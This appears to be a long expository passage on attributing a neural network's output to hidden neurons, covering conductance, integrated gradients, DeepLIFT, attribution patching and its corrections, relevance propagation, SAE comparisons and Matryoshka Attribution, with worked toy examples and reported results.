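∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

Substituting this into the first formula splits IGᵢ into one term per neuron:

Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

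These terms form a table with a row for each input feature and a column for each neuron. Each row adds up to that feature's integrated gradients, and each column adds up to that neuron's conductance. The row totals and column totals must have the same sum, F(x) − F(x′), so conductance is complete for the layer.

The proof applies only to a layer that all information passes through on its way from the input to the output. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each MLP block, so the conductances of the block's hidden neurons need not add up to the whole change in the output. Adding scores across successive layers would count the same change more than once.

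Computing every entry of the table requires the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their TensorFlow code for this scaled badly, and they limited one of their main experiments to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the difficulty with a short piece of algebra. Since xᵢ(α) = x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ equals dxᵢ/dα. Moving it inside the integral and adding up a column gives

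Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · (Σᵢ ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ · dxᵢ/dα) dα = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dα dα

By the chain rule, the bracket equals dhⱼ/dα, so the gradients with respect to the inputs disappear. The result is path integrated gradients, the general form of the method that allows any path, applied to the hidden layer. The path is traced by the layer's activations as the input moves from x′ to x. Completeness follows because the sum over j of ∂F/∂hⱼ · dhⱼ/dα is dF/dα, and its integral from 0 to 1 is F(x) − F(x′).

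In practice one divides the line into n equal steps, with x⁽⁰⁾ = x′ and x⁽ⁿ⁾ = x, and computes

Condⱼ ≈ Σₖ ∂F/∂hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) · [hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)], for k = 1 to n

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, however many neurons the layer has. With five steps in network A, the gradient of h1 is 1 at x = 0.2 and 0.4 and zero at the other three points, so h1 scores 0.4. The three scores add up to 0.5, which is 0.2 less than the true change. With 51 steps, the gap shrinks to 0.02. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation calls this gap the convergence delta and offers it as a check on the result. Captum uses 50 steps by default and chooses the points with a more accurate rule, Gauss–Legendre quadrature.

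A small gap shows that the integral is accurate, but the baseline needs a separate check. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest vectors of zeros for text. In *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024), Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues tested that choice on MonoBERT, a transformer that judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They measured the average difference between the probabilities of "relevant" and "non-relevant" on 1,000 examples, which should be near zero for a neutral baseline. The difference was 1 for the original text and still 0.67 when they replaced every token's vector with zeros. Replacing every token with the padding token lowered it to 0.21, so they used that as the baseline, although it was not fully neutral. Replacing only the query had no effect.

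You can also find the neurons behind one region of an attribution map by adding up only part of a column. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, did this for a photograph of two traffic lights. They scored the neurons of a convolutional layer by their contribution to the right-hand light's attribution, then set the top 1% to zero. The network's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attribution map shifted to the left-hand light. When they instead removed the top 1% by total conductance, confidence fell to 0.939 and the map scattered across the picture.

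### Two paths and a clash of names

The choice of path also affects the scores. According to Captum, layer integrated gradients follows a straight line from the layer's activations at the baseline to its activations at the input. Layer conductance follows a straight line from the baseline to the input itself, so the activations follow whatever curve the lower layers produce. A reply in *Manually calculating integrated gradient*, a PyTorch forum thread, notes that a straight line in one space is unlikely to be straight in the other. In network A the activations are proportional to x, so the paths coincide and the methods agree.

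Conductance and layer integrated gradients give different scores after a small change to network A. In the changed network, h1 rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1, and everything else stays the same. F(1) is still 0.7. As x rises from 0, h1 + h2 equals 3x at first, reaches the cap at x = 1/3 and never drops below it again. Conductance gives h1 two-thirds, h2 one-third and h3 −0.3, while layer integrated gradients gives them 0, 1 and −0.3. Both sets add up to 0.7, but conductance gives the highest score to h1, which is inactive on both the input and the baseline. Layer integrated gradients avoids this by evaluating the upper layers at states that no input produces, such as h1 = 0 and h2 = 0.5.

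The theory doesn't settle which path is better. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* claimed that only path methods satisfy a certain set of axioms, relying on a theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claim is false for neural networks. The cost-sharing theorem assumes that the total cost never falls as demands rise, but a network's output can fall as its inputs rise. They repaired the result by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. The repaired theorem covers only paths on which no coordinate reverses direction, and hidden activations can reverse, as h1 does here. *Interpretability*, a post on attribution between layers, favors the straight line between activations, arguing that only this choice also behaves consistently when one changes the coordinates of the starting layer.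 Dhamdhere and colleagues claim only that their definition is mathematically natural.

The name "Neuron Integrated Gradients" refers to two different methods. Shrikumar and colleagues gave it to their fast version of conductance, and Vast and colleagues use it in the same sense. Captum's *Neuron Attribution* documentation uses it for integrated gradients with a neuron's activation as the output. The table uses Captum's names.

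| Name in the library | What gets the scores | What the scores explain |
|---|---|---|
| LayerConductance | Neurons in a layer | The change in the output, along the curve of activations |
| LayerIntegratedGradients | Neurons in a layer | The change in the output, along a straight line between activations |
| NeuronConductance | Input features | The part of the output change that passes through one neuron |
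| NeuronIntegratedGradients | Input features | The change in one neuron's activation |

Shrikumar and colleagues' method is therefore LayerConductance. It gives h3 in network A a score of −0.3. NeuronIntegratedGradients gives the input x a score of 3 for the same neuron, because h3 rises by 3.

### How well conductance does in experiments

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the four scores on two networks. The first was an Inception image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers they studied. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, ablated them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted class. They did the same for the other three scores. The second network was a small convolutional network that classifies the sentiment of reviews, with 256 filters that each cover three to six words.

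They also ran a feature selection test on the image network. They chose four sets of five ImageNet classes (one of dog breeds, one of water vessels and two random). For each set, they picked the filters with the highest total scores on training images and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Measure | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, sentiment | Classifier accuracy, 5 filters | Classifier accuracy, 20 filters |
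|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 | 56.9% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 | 68.9% | 87.8% |

Gradient times activation matched ablation best in both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, because ablating one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient with a large step. That is a good reason to discount the match if the aim is to divide up the output, but the high correlation is an advantage for someone who wants to know what removing a single filter would do. In network A, too, gradient times activation matches the single-neuron ablation scores exactly, and conductance doesn't.

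The negative correlation for internal influence in the sentiment network is an example of the sign problem in a real model. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the correlation to the missing scale factors. One of these factors, the word vectors, had mostly negative values.

Conductance did better when several filters were removed together. Removing the filters with the highest conductance changed the image network's prediction after 3.7 filters on average. Only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs. The paper gives no equivalent figure for gradient times activation, which would have been the more interesting comparison.

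In the feature selection test, conductance led clearly with five filters and slightly with twenty. On water vessels with 15 filters, internal influence scored slightly higher (72.0% against 70.7%). Each set had only about 100 test images, so differences of a few points mean little. The test also measures what a filter encodes rather than what it contributes to the original network's output. The abstract of the published version, also titled *How Important is a Neuron?*, nevertheless lists feature selection as the empirical evidence and no longer mentions ablation.

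Dhamdhere and colleagues then used conductance to study how the sentiment network works. Over about 4,000 sentences, almost every filter had only positive or only negative conductance, so most filters contributed to only one side of the decision. To look for filters that respond to negation, they used the sentence "this is not good" and found three with high conductance whose attribution fell mainly on "not good". Other sentences with high conductance for these filters included negations and weaker qualifications such as "if not memorable", along with some stray errors. The filters they found in the same way for "not bad" responded more consistently to negation.

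They concluded that the network understands negation and has dedicated filters for it, which is more than their evidence supports. They listed a few high-scoring sentences for each phrase but didn't report how often the filters respond to sentences without a negation. They also didn't test whether removing the filters makes the network treat "not good" as "good".

Lundstrom and colleagues tested conductance on ResNet-152, a much deeper image network, by averaging each neuron's score over the training images and setting neurons to zero in order of score. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, and removing the lowest-scoring first did less harm than removing them at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order hardly mattered. They suggest that a classifier with 1,000 classes spreads importance evenly over that layer. When they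 averaged over photographs of lemons alone, removing the top neurons in either layer quickly ruined the network's recognition of lemons, so an average over all classes can miss neurons that matter a great deal for one class.

### DeepLIFT, a faster alternative

DeepLIFT is an older method that also compares the input with a baseline and produces complete scores, but it needs no integral. It works backwards through the network like an ordinary gradient computation, except at the nonlinear functions, where its simpler version, the Rescale rule, replaces the gradient with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. In network A, the sum h1 + h2 goes from 0 to 2 while the capped value goes from 0 to 1, so this ratio is 0.5. A single backward pass gives scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3, the same as conductance.

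Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods on a network that reads handwritten digits. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on a black image and reset them all to those values. They then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. By default, DeepLIFT combines the Rescale rule with a more complicated rule, RevealCancel, which it uses on fully connected layers.

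| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| DeepLIFT, default | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 |
| Gradient times difference from baseline | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 |

DeepLIFT's default setting had 8% less error than conductance in the first layer and 43% less in the second, and it ran in a small fraction of the time. Part of the speed difference came from how the conductance code grouped its computations, which Shrikumar and colleagues say they could improve. The accuracy advantage came entirely from RevealCancel, which Captum doesn't implement. A plain gradient did as well as conductance, so saturation evidently had little effect in this test. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against expecting the same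 elsewhere.

DeepLIFT's main theoretical drawback is that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because its rules apply to each network's individual operations. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues don't recommend it in every case, despite its results.

### An impossibility theorem

Completeness is the main formal advantage of conductance over the simpler scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness does not help at all for some purposes. They studied whether an input feature's score shows how the output would respond to a change in that feature near the current input. For example, a bank customer may want to know whether a higher income would improve their chance of getting a loan.

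The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are generally rich enough.

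Suppose a user has to decide from the score alone which of two behaviours the model has near x, such as rising or falling. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Whatever rule the user adopts,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule based on the score can guarantee anything better.

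A model that depends on one feature shows why. Completeness forces that feature's score to be F(x) − F(x′), regardless of what the function does near x. A function that rises at x and one that falls at x can both be bent outside the neighbourhood of x so that F(x) − F(x′) is the same. The feature then has the same score in both models, even though they behave in opposite ways near x. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

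This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tried to infer from the scores whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was near chance on images. For small enough changes, a plain gradient is provably reliable where complete and linear methods are not.

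Much of this carries over to hidden neurons, because the upper part of a network, U, is itself a model whose inputs are the layer's activations. Layer integrated gradients is complete and linear for U. Conductance uses a path that also depends on the lower layers, but the argument still holds. If U is a sum of one-neuron functions uⱼ, conductance gives each neuron uⱼ(hⱼ(x)) − uⱼ(hⱼ(x′)) on any path, and the same pairs of curves are counterexamples. So a positive conductance doesn't imply that raising the neuron a little would raise the output. In network A, h1 scores 0.5, yet a small change to h1 at x = 1 doesn't change the output. The problem disappears if the layers above are linear, since the gradient is then the same everywhere.

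The theorem does not rule out using conductance to predict the effect of ablation. In these counterexamples, uⱼ(hⱼ(x)) − uⱼ(hⱼ(x′)) is exactly the effect of resetting the neuron to its baseline value, so conductance predicts that effect perfectly. Its predictions are inaccurate when neurons interact, as h1 and h2 do, but the correlations of 0.79 and 0.88 with ablation suggest that the errors were moderate in those two networks.

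Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing it by running the model. One can test whether the output depends on a feature within a distance δ by evaluating the model at n random points in that range. If the output's slope never exceeds L, the test detects a change of size ε with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, and it has no false positives. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features varied together. In their example with ten pixels, detecting a dependence with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 evaluations.

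Testing one hidden neuron directly takes little computation. It involves storing the layer's activations, setting the neuron to a dozen different values, and rerunning the layers above it to see how the output responds over the whole range. Doing this for every neuron would require the heavy computation that gradients were meant to avoid, so it makes sense to use gradient scores to choose a shortlist of neurons to test directly.

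## Scoring every component of a language model

Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden MLP neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in all. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token position. Activation patching, which copies one activation at a time from another run, would take at least 458,752 forward passes to score every neuron on a single prompt. For models of this size, researchers either estimate the effects of patching from gradients or train a set of scores directly.

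### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, estimates the effect of every patch from a single backward pass. Let a be a component's activation on the original prompt and a′ its activation on a matched prompt, so that patching changes it by δ = a′ − a. Let M(a) be the output metric as a function of this one activation, with the later layers free to respond. Activation patching measures

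Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the curve M with its tangent at a, which gives M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + δ · ∂M/∂a. Subtracting M(a) leaves the estimate

Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Scoring every component takes three passes, no matter how many components the model has. One forward pass on each of the two prompts records a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass on the original prompt computes all the gradients.

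*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a neuron must meet two conditions to score highly. For the prompts "The parents" and "The parent", for example, the neuron's activation must differ between the plural and singular prompts, and the model's choice of verb must depend on that activation. Many neurons meet only the first condition.

When the replacement value is zero, the formula is gradient times activation with the sign reversed. In network A, the estimates match the measured effects exactly in both directions, because no single patch takes the network across the bend at the cap. But estimates of single-component effects can't be more informative than the effects themselves, so they don't divide the credit between h1 and h2 either.

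Attribution patching's estimates are sometimes very poor in real models. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared attribution patching with activation patching on 100 prompts from the IOI task, in which the model must choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation between their results was 0.006. For π0.5, a model that controls robots, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.089, which was not statistically significant. For one type of altered input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but activation patching found a negative one.

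Saturation is a common cause of failure because it leaves the gradient close to zero at the original activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the usual remedy of applying integrated gradients along the path between the two prompts.

### Correcting the estimate

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, carry the Taylor expansion one term further:

Δ = δ · ∂M/∂a + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

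H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of M with respect to the entries of a. For a single neuron it is one number, M″(a), and the new term is ½ M″(a) δ². Adding this term to the estimate corrects for the curvature of M at a. Dividing its size by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |Δ̂|

Suppose M(a) = a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 3.

- The true change is 9 − 1 = 8.
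- The gradient at a = 1 is 2 and the patch moves a by 2, so the estimate is 4.
- The second derivative is 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4.
- The reliability score is 4/4 = 1.

Lower scores are better. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, so even the estimate's sign is in doubt. Here the corrected estimate is exactly 8, because a square has no third-order term. In a real network, the remainder can grow with the cube of δ, and a single correction may overshoot if the two activations are far apart. Zhang and Wang therefore also split the patch into K equal steps and apply both terms at each step, which shrinks the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K².

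Most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, not from the neuron's own activation function. Across three model families, they found that the curvature of the whole network above the neuron was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. The activation function's second derivative is easy to calculate, but using it to correct the estimates produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction. Correcting the error requires a second backward pass through the layers above the neuron.

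The table shows some of the results. The error is the average over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the greater-than task, the model completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should prefer years after 1732.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
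|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Too expensive |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Too expensive |

On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the one-step correction more than doubled the error. No method did well on factual recall, so gradient estimates call for extra caution in studies of how a model retrieves facts. When Zhang and Wang scored hidden MLP neurons before the activation function, the one-step correction reduced the error by 56–67%. It changed the error by only 2–7% after the activation function, where they found the response already close to linear.

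In the IOI results for GPT-2, one attention head that detects repeated names ranks 7th by activation patching. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, which would leave it off most shortlists. The head's reliability score of 1.32 indicates the problem, and the correction raises its rank to 12th.

The reliability score also raises many false alarms. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. Zhang and Wang suggest computing the score first and then correcting only the flagged components. However, the score already includes the one-step correction, so this order saves computation only if the flagged components then get a method that needs more computation, such as the five-step version or an actual patch.

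Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use actual patches to correct the estimates. This works because the errors have a pattern. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and on a single prompt many of the errors had the same sign. The method patches a sample of components with small, medium and large estimates, and adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every component it does not patch. It uses the remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. With 256 patches per layer, this reduced the average error for the neurons of Gemma-2-9B by 17–26%, compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

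The gain is larger for average effects over many prompts, because the error for a given component tends to be similar from one prompt to the next. Zhang and colleagues measured each component's average error on a few calibration prompts and added it to the averages for new prompts. On factual recall, this removed 75–79% of the error without any patching on the new prompts. They project that the calibration saves more computation than it uses within a few thousand prompts.

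### Attention scores that compensate for each other

Estimating the effects of single patches more accurately doesn't help if those effects are misleading. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, found such a case in the attention mechanism. An attention head computes its weights by applying softmax to the positions' scores, and its output is the weighted sum of the positions' value vectors.

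Suppose a head has weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If you remove the first position's score, softmax moves that position's weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The same happens if you remove only the second score. If you remove both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0. The first two positions are redundant in the same way as h1 and h2 in network A. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair.

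Gradients miss it too. Let uⱼ be the score of position j, sⱼ its weight, and gⱼ the gradient of the output z with respect to that weight. Then

∂z/∂uⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

In the example, g is 1, 1 and 0 at the three positions. In the sum for the first position, the second position's term is zero because the two gradients are equal, and the third's is zero because its weight is zero. The gradient for the first position's score is therefore zero, even though the weight on the first two positions accounts for the whole output. Any earlier component that helps set these scores gets no credit for it.

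Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate the effect of removing several scores together. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged but recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature in the backward pass, which makes the weights more even. If they become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08 for the first position, ignoring a constant that depends on the temperature. The gradient is nonzero because the third position, which has a different value, now has some weight. Edin and colleagues chose the higher temperature by experiment rather than deriving it from theory. They tried several techniques and kept the ones that came closest to the effect of joint ablation while also giving faithful explanations.

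GIM also changes how gradients pass through normalisation and through products, in the same way as RelP.

GIM estimates joint effects, so its scores should differ from the results of patching one component at a time. In Zhang and Wang's tests, it estimated those results significantly less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the IOI task with GPT-2, its error was 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. Zhang and Wang don't consider this a flaw, because GIM is meant to select connections that reproduce a behaviour together, but it does make GIM the wrong method for predicting the effect of a single ablation.

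### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation is an older technique, first used to explain image classifiers. It treats the output metric as a quantity of relevance and passes it down through the network. Each component receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the components above it, and the rules aim to keep the total the same from layer to layer. A component's relevance is its activation times a propagation coefficient, ρ. Relevance patching, or RelP, puts this coefficient in place of the gradient in attribution patching:

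RelP score = (a′ − a) · ρ

For a transformer, you can compute ρ with an ordinary backward pass and a few changes.

| Operation | In the forward pass | In RelP's backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides the residual stream by a factor that depends on its size | The factor is a constant |
| Attention | Mixes values according to the attention weights | The weights are constants |
| Activation function | Multiplies x by a factor that depends on x | The factor is a constant |
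| Gated MLP | Multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input | The gradient is halved |

The last row applies to Llama and most other recent models. In these, a hidden neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which has passed through the activation function and gates the other.

Products need a special rule because input times gradient counts them twice. In 2 × 3 = 6, for example, the gradient with respect to the first factor is 3, so that factor gets a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to the second is 2, so it gets 3 × 2 = 6. The credits add up to 12, twice the output. The half rule halves each credit to 3, so the total is 6.

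A credit of 6 for either factor is correct on its own, since setting that factor to zero removes the whole 6. It becomes wrong when both factors depend on the same earlier component. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero changes the product by 180, but input times gradient gives 360. Halving each factor's credit gives the correct 180. Without this rule, relevance would double at each gated MLP, and in a deep network it may pass through dozens of them.

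Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B, and found that RelP agreed better with activation patching across model families and sizes. The improvement was largest for the residual stream and MLP outputs. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods take three passes. The tests used only one task, though, and they give little evidence about individual neurons because they added up the scores within each vector.

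The main drawback of RelP is that it treats attention weights as constants, so a component that matters only because it directs a head's attention to the right word gets no credit. A related method, AttnLRP, does credit such components because it applies the half rule to queries and keys.

RelP also normally uses a matched prompt. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) do not use one in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They start from the vector that the model uses to compute the target token's logit and carry it backward through the network. Along the way, they divide it between the query, key and value paths of each head and between the two factors of each gated neuron. A component's score is the product of its output and the vector that reaches it. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, multiplies every component's output by the original vector instead, so it misses any effect that passes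 through later layers and is least informative about early layers.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

Because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, much of the recent work on circuits (small sets of components that carry a behaviour) has replaced them with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers,

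f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

and then reconstructs x from that list. Training pushes it to reconstruct x accurately with only a few nonzero features at a time, in the hope that each feature will stand for one concept. Features can receive attribution scores just as neurons can. But the reconstruction is never perfect, and the part it misses, called the error term, has no interpretation.

Arora and colleagues tested whether this replacement is necessary. They used Llama 3.1 8B and pairs of singular and plural sentence openings. Their output metric was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The openings ranged from "The parents" to harder cases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model must ignore the nearer noun. Each of the four sentence types had 300 pairs for computing scores and 40 for testing.

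They computed a score for every unit (a neuron or feature at one token position), averaged it over the 300 pairs and kept the k units with the highest scores as the circuit. They then set all the other units to their mean activations. If m is the average logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

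The ideal faithfulness is 1. Circuit completeness uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the network intact, so its ideal value is 0. For example, suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 and it falls to 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that gives 3.6 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9. If the rest of the network gives 1 with the circuit ablated, circuit completeness is 0.25, so the circuit has left out some units that could perform the same function.

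Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features used MLP outputs, the numbers that the MLP block adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues also scored MLP activations, the values of the hidden neurons just before the final projection. Their most important finding is that, with integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs that performed similarly. SAE features were still somewhat better.

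Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons, out of 458,752 at each token position, were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. The pattern was similar in tests on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and in tests on Llama that had no matched sentences and used an activation of zero as the baseline.

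Arora and colleagues suggest that MLP activations do better because the activation function acts on each hidden neuron separately. The projection then spreads each neuron's contribution over all 4,096 entries of the residual stream, so preserving one neuron's effect may require keeping many entries. The distribution of scores fits this explanation. MLP activations had more extreme scores than the other units, and a circuit needs fewer of them to reach the same total effect. Their high scores were also spread more evenly over the layers than those of MLP outputs, which were concentrated in the last two.

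Using neurons has practical advantages too. They are part of the model, so there is no error term and no extra network to train, and researchers can study them at any stage of training. The result does not show that a neuron is as easy to understand as an SAE feature, because the neurons in a small circuit may each have several unrelated roles. The model's behavior on short, templated sentences may also be unusually easy to explain with a few units. Still, the comparison weakens the case for SAEs where it rests on sparsity alone, and Arora and colleagues reasonably ask that new methods of this kind include hidden neurons as a baseline.

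Arora and colleagues then traced 50 questions that take two steps of reasoning, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. A 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues had used a method similar to SAEs to find features for the intermediate steps in another model. Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits as the output metric and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of it. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active in every dataset and at many positions.

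For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. The team picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of a different state.

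One neuron in layer 23, automatically described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a particularly clear effect. Changing its activation alone could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in more than half of the 50 questions.

These interventions are good evidence that the neurons influence the steps they are named after, but weaker evidence that the six groups make up the mechanism. Arora and colleagues chose 23 of the 257 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and picked each group's multiplier after trying a range. The groups leave out the other 234 neurons, which also had high scores. They acknowledge that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

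### Learning which components to keep

Ranking components by their individual scores and keeping the top 200 may not give the best set of 200, because two redundant components may both score highly or both score zero. Mask learning searches for a good set directly. It gives every component a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its normal activation to keep, then adjusts these numbers by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed. Earlier versions added a penalty for each component kept. The penalty needed a lot of tuning, and each set size needed its own training run.

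In September 2026 Arora and colleagues, in this case a team at Stanford, introduced Matryoshka Attribution, which learns a single ranking for sets of every size. It starts with a score of zero for each of n components and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and n − 1, and pick a pair of matched prompts.
2. Turn the scores into a mask, αᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c). Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and c is the constant that makes the mask values add up to k.
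3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace each component's activation with a mixture of αᵢ parts its normal value and 1 − αᵢ parts its value on the other prompt.
4. Measure how well the model keeps its original behaviour, and use the gradient to update the scores.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, c is about −1.1 and the mask is 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, c is about 1.1 and the mask is 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises as the budget grows, but the order stays the same, so the set for a small budget sits inside the set for a larger one. This nesting is why the method is named after Russian dolls. The budget changes at each step, so the same scores have to work for small and large sets. The mask is soft only during training. To test the result, one keeps the top k components completely and replaces the rest.

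The first training step is closely related to integrated gradients. While all the scores are equal, every mask value is t = k/n, so the model is at a point on the path between the two prompts, with every component mixed in the same proportion. The gradient for component i at that point is

t(1 − t) × (its activation difference times gradient − the average of that product over all components)

The first update, averaged over random budgets, is proportional to a form of integrated gradients with the average score subtracted. This form weights the gradient at each point t on the path by 6t(1 − t), which is largest in the middle.

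In Network A, if the aim is to maximise F, the expected first update to the three scores is exactly proportional to the conductance scores (0.5, 0.5 and −0.3) minus their average of 0.23, which gives 0.27, 0.27 and −0.53. After the first step the two methods differ, because integrated gradients still treats all components alike, while Matryoshka Attribution increasingly tests each component in a network where the important ones are mostly intact and the unimportant ones mostly replaced.

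Arora and colleagues argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which covers complete and linear methods, doesn't apply to these scores, even though they are related to integrated gradients. The scores are not complete, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every mask unchanged, so their sum carries no information. They are not linear either. If a model had only one component, the budget alone would fix its mask value, and its score would stay at zero. Linearity would then require every component to score zero in any model that is a sum of one-component functions.

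They consider a second argument more important. Matryoshka Attribution lets the user choose the loss function, so it can optimise directly for the user's task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had recommended.

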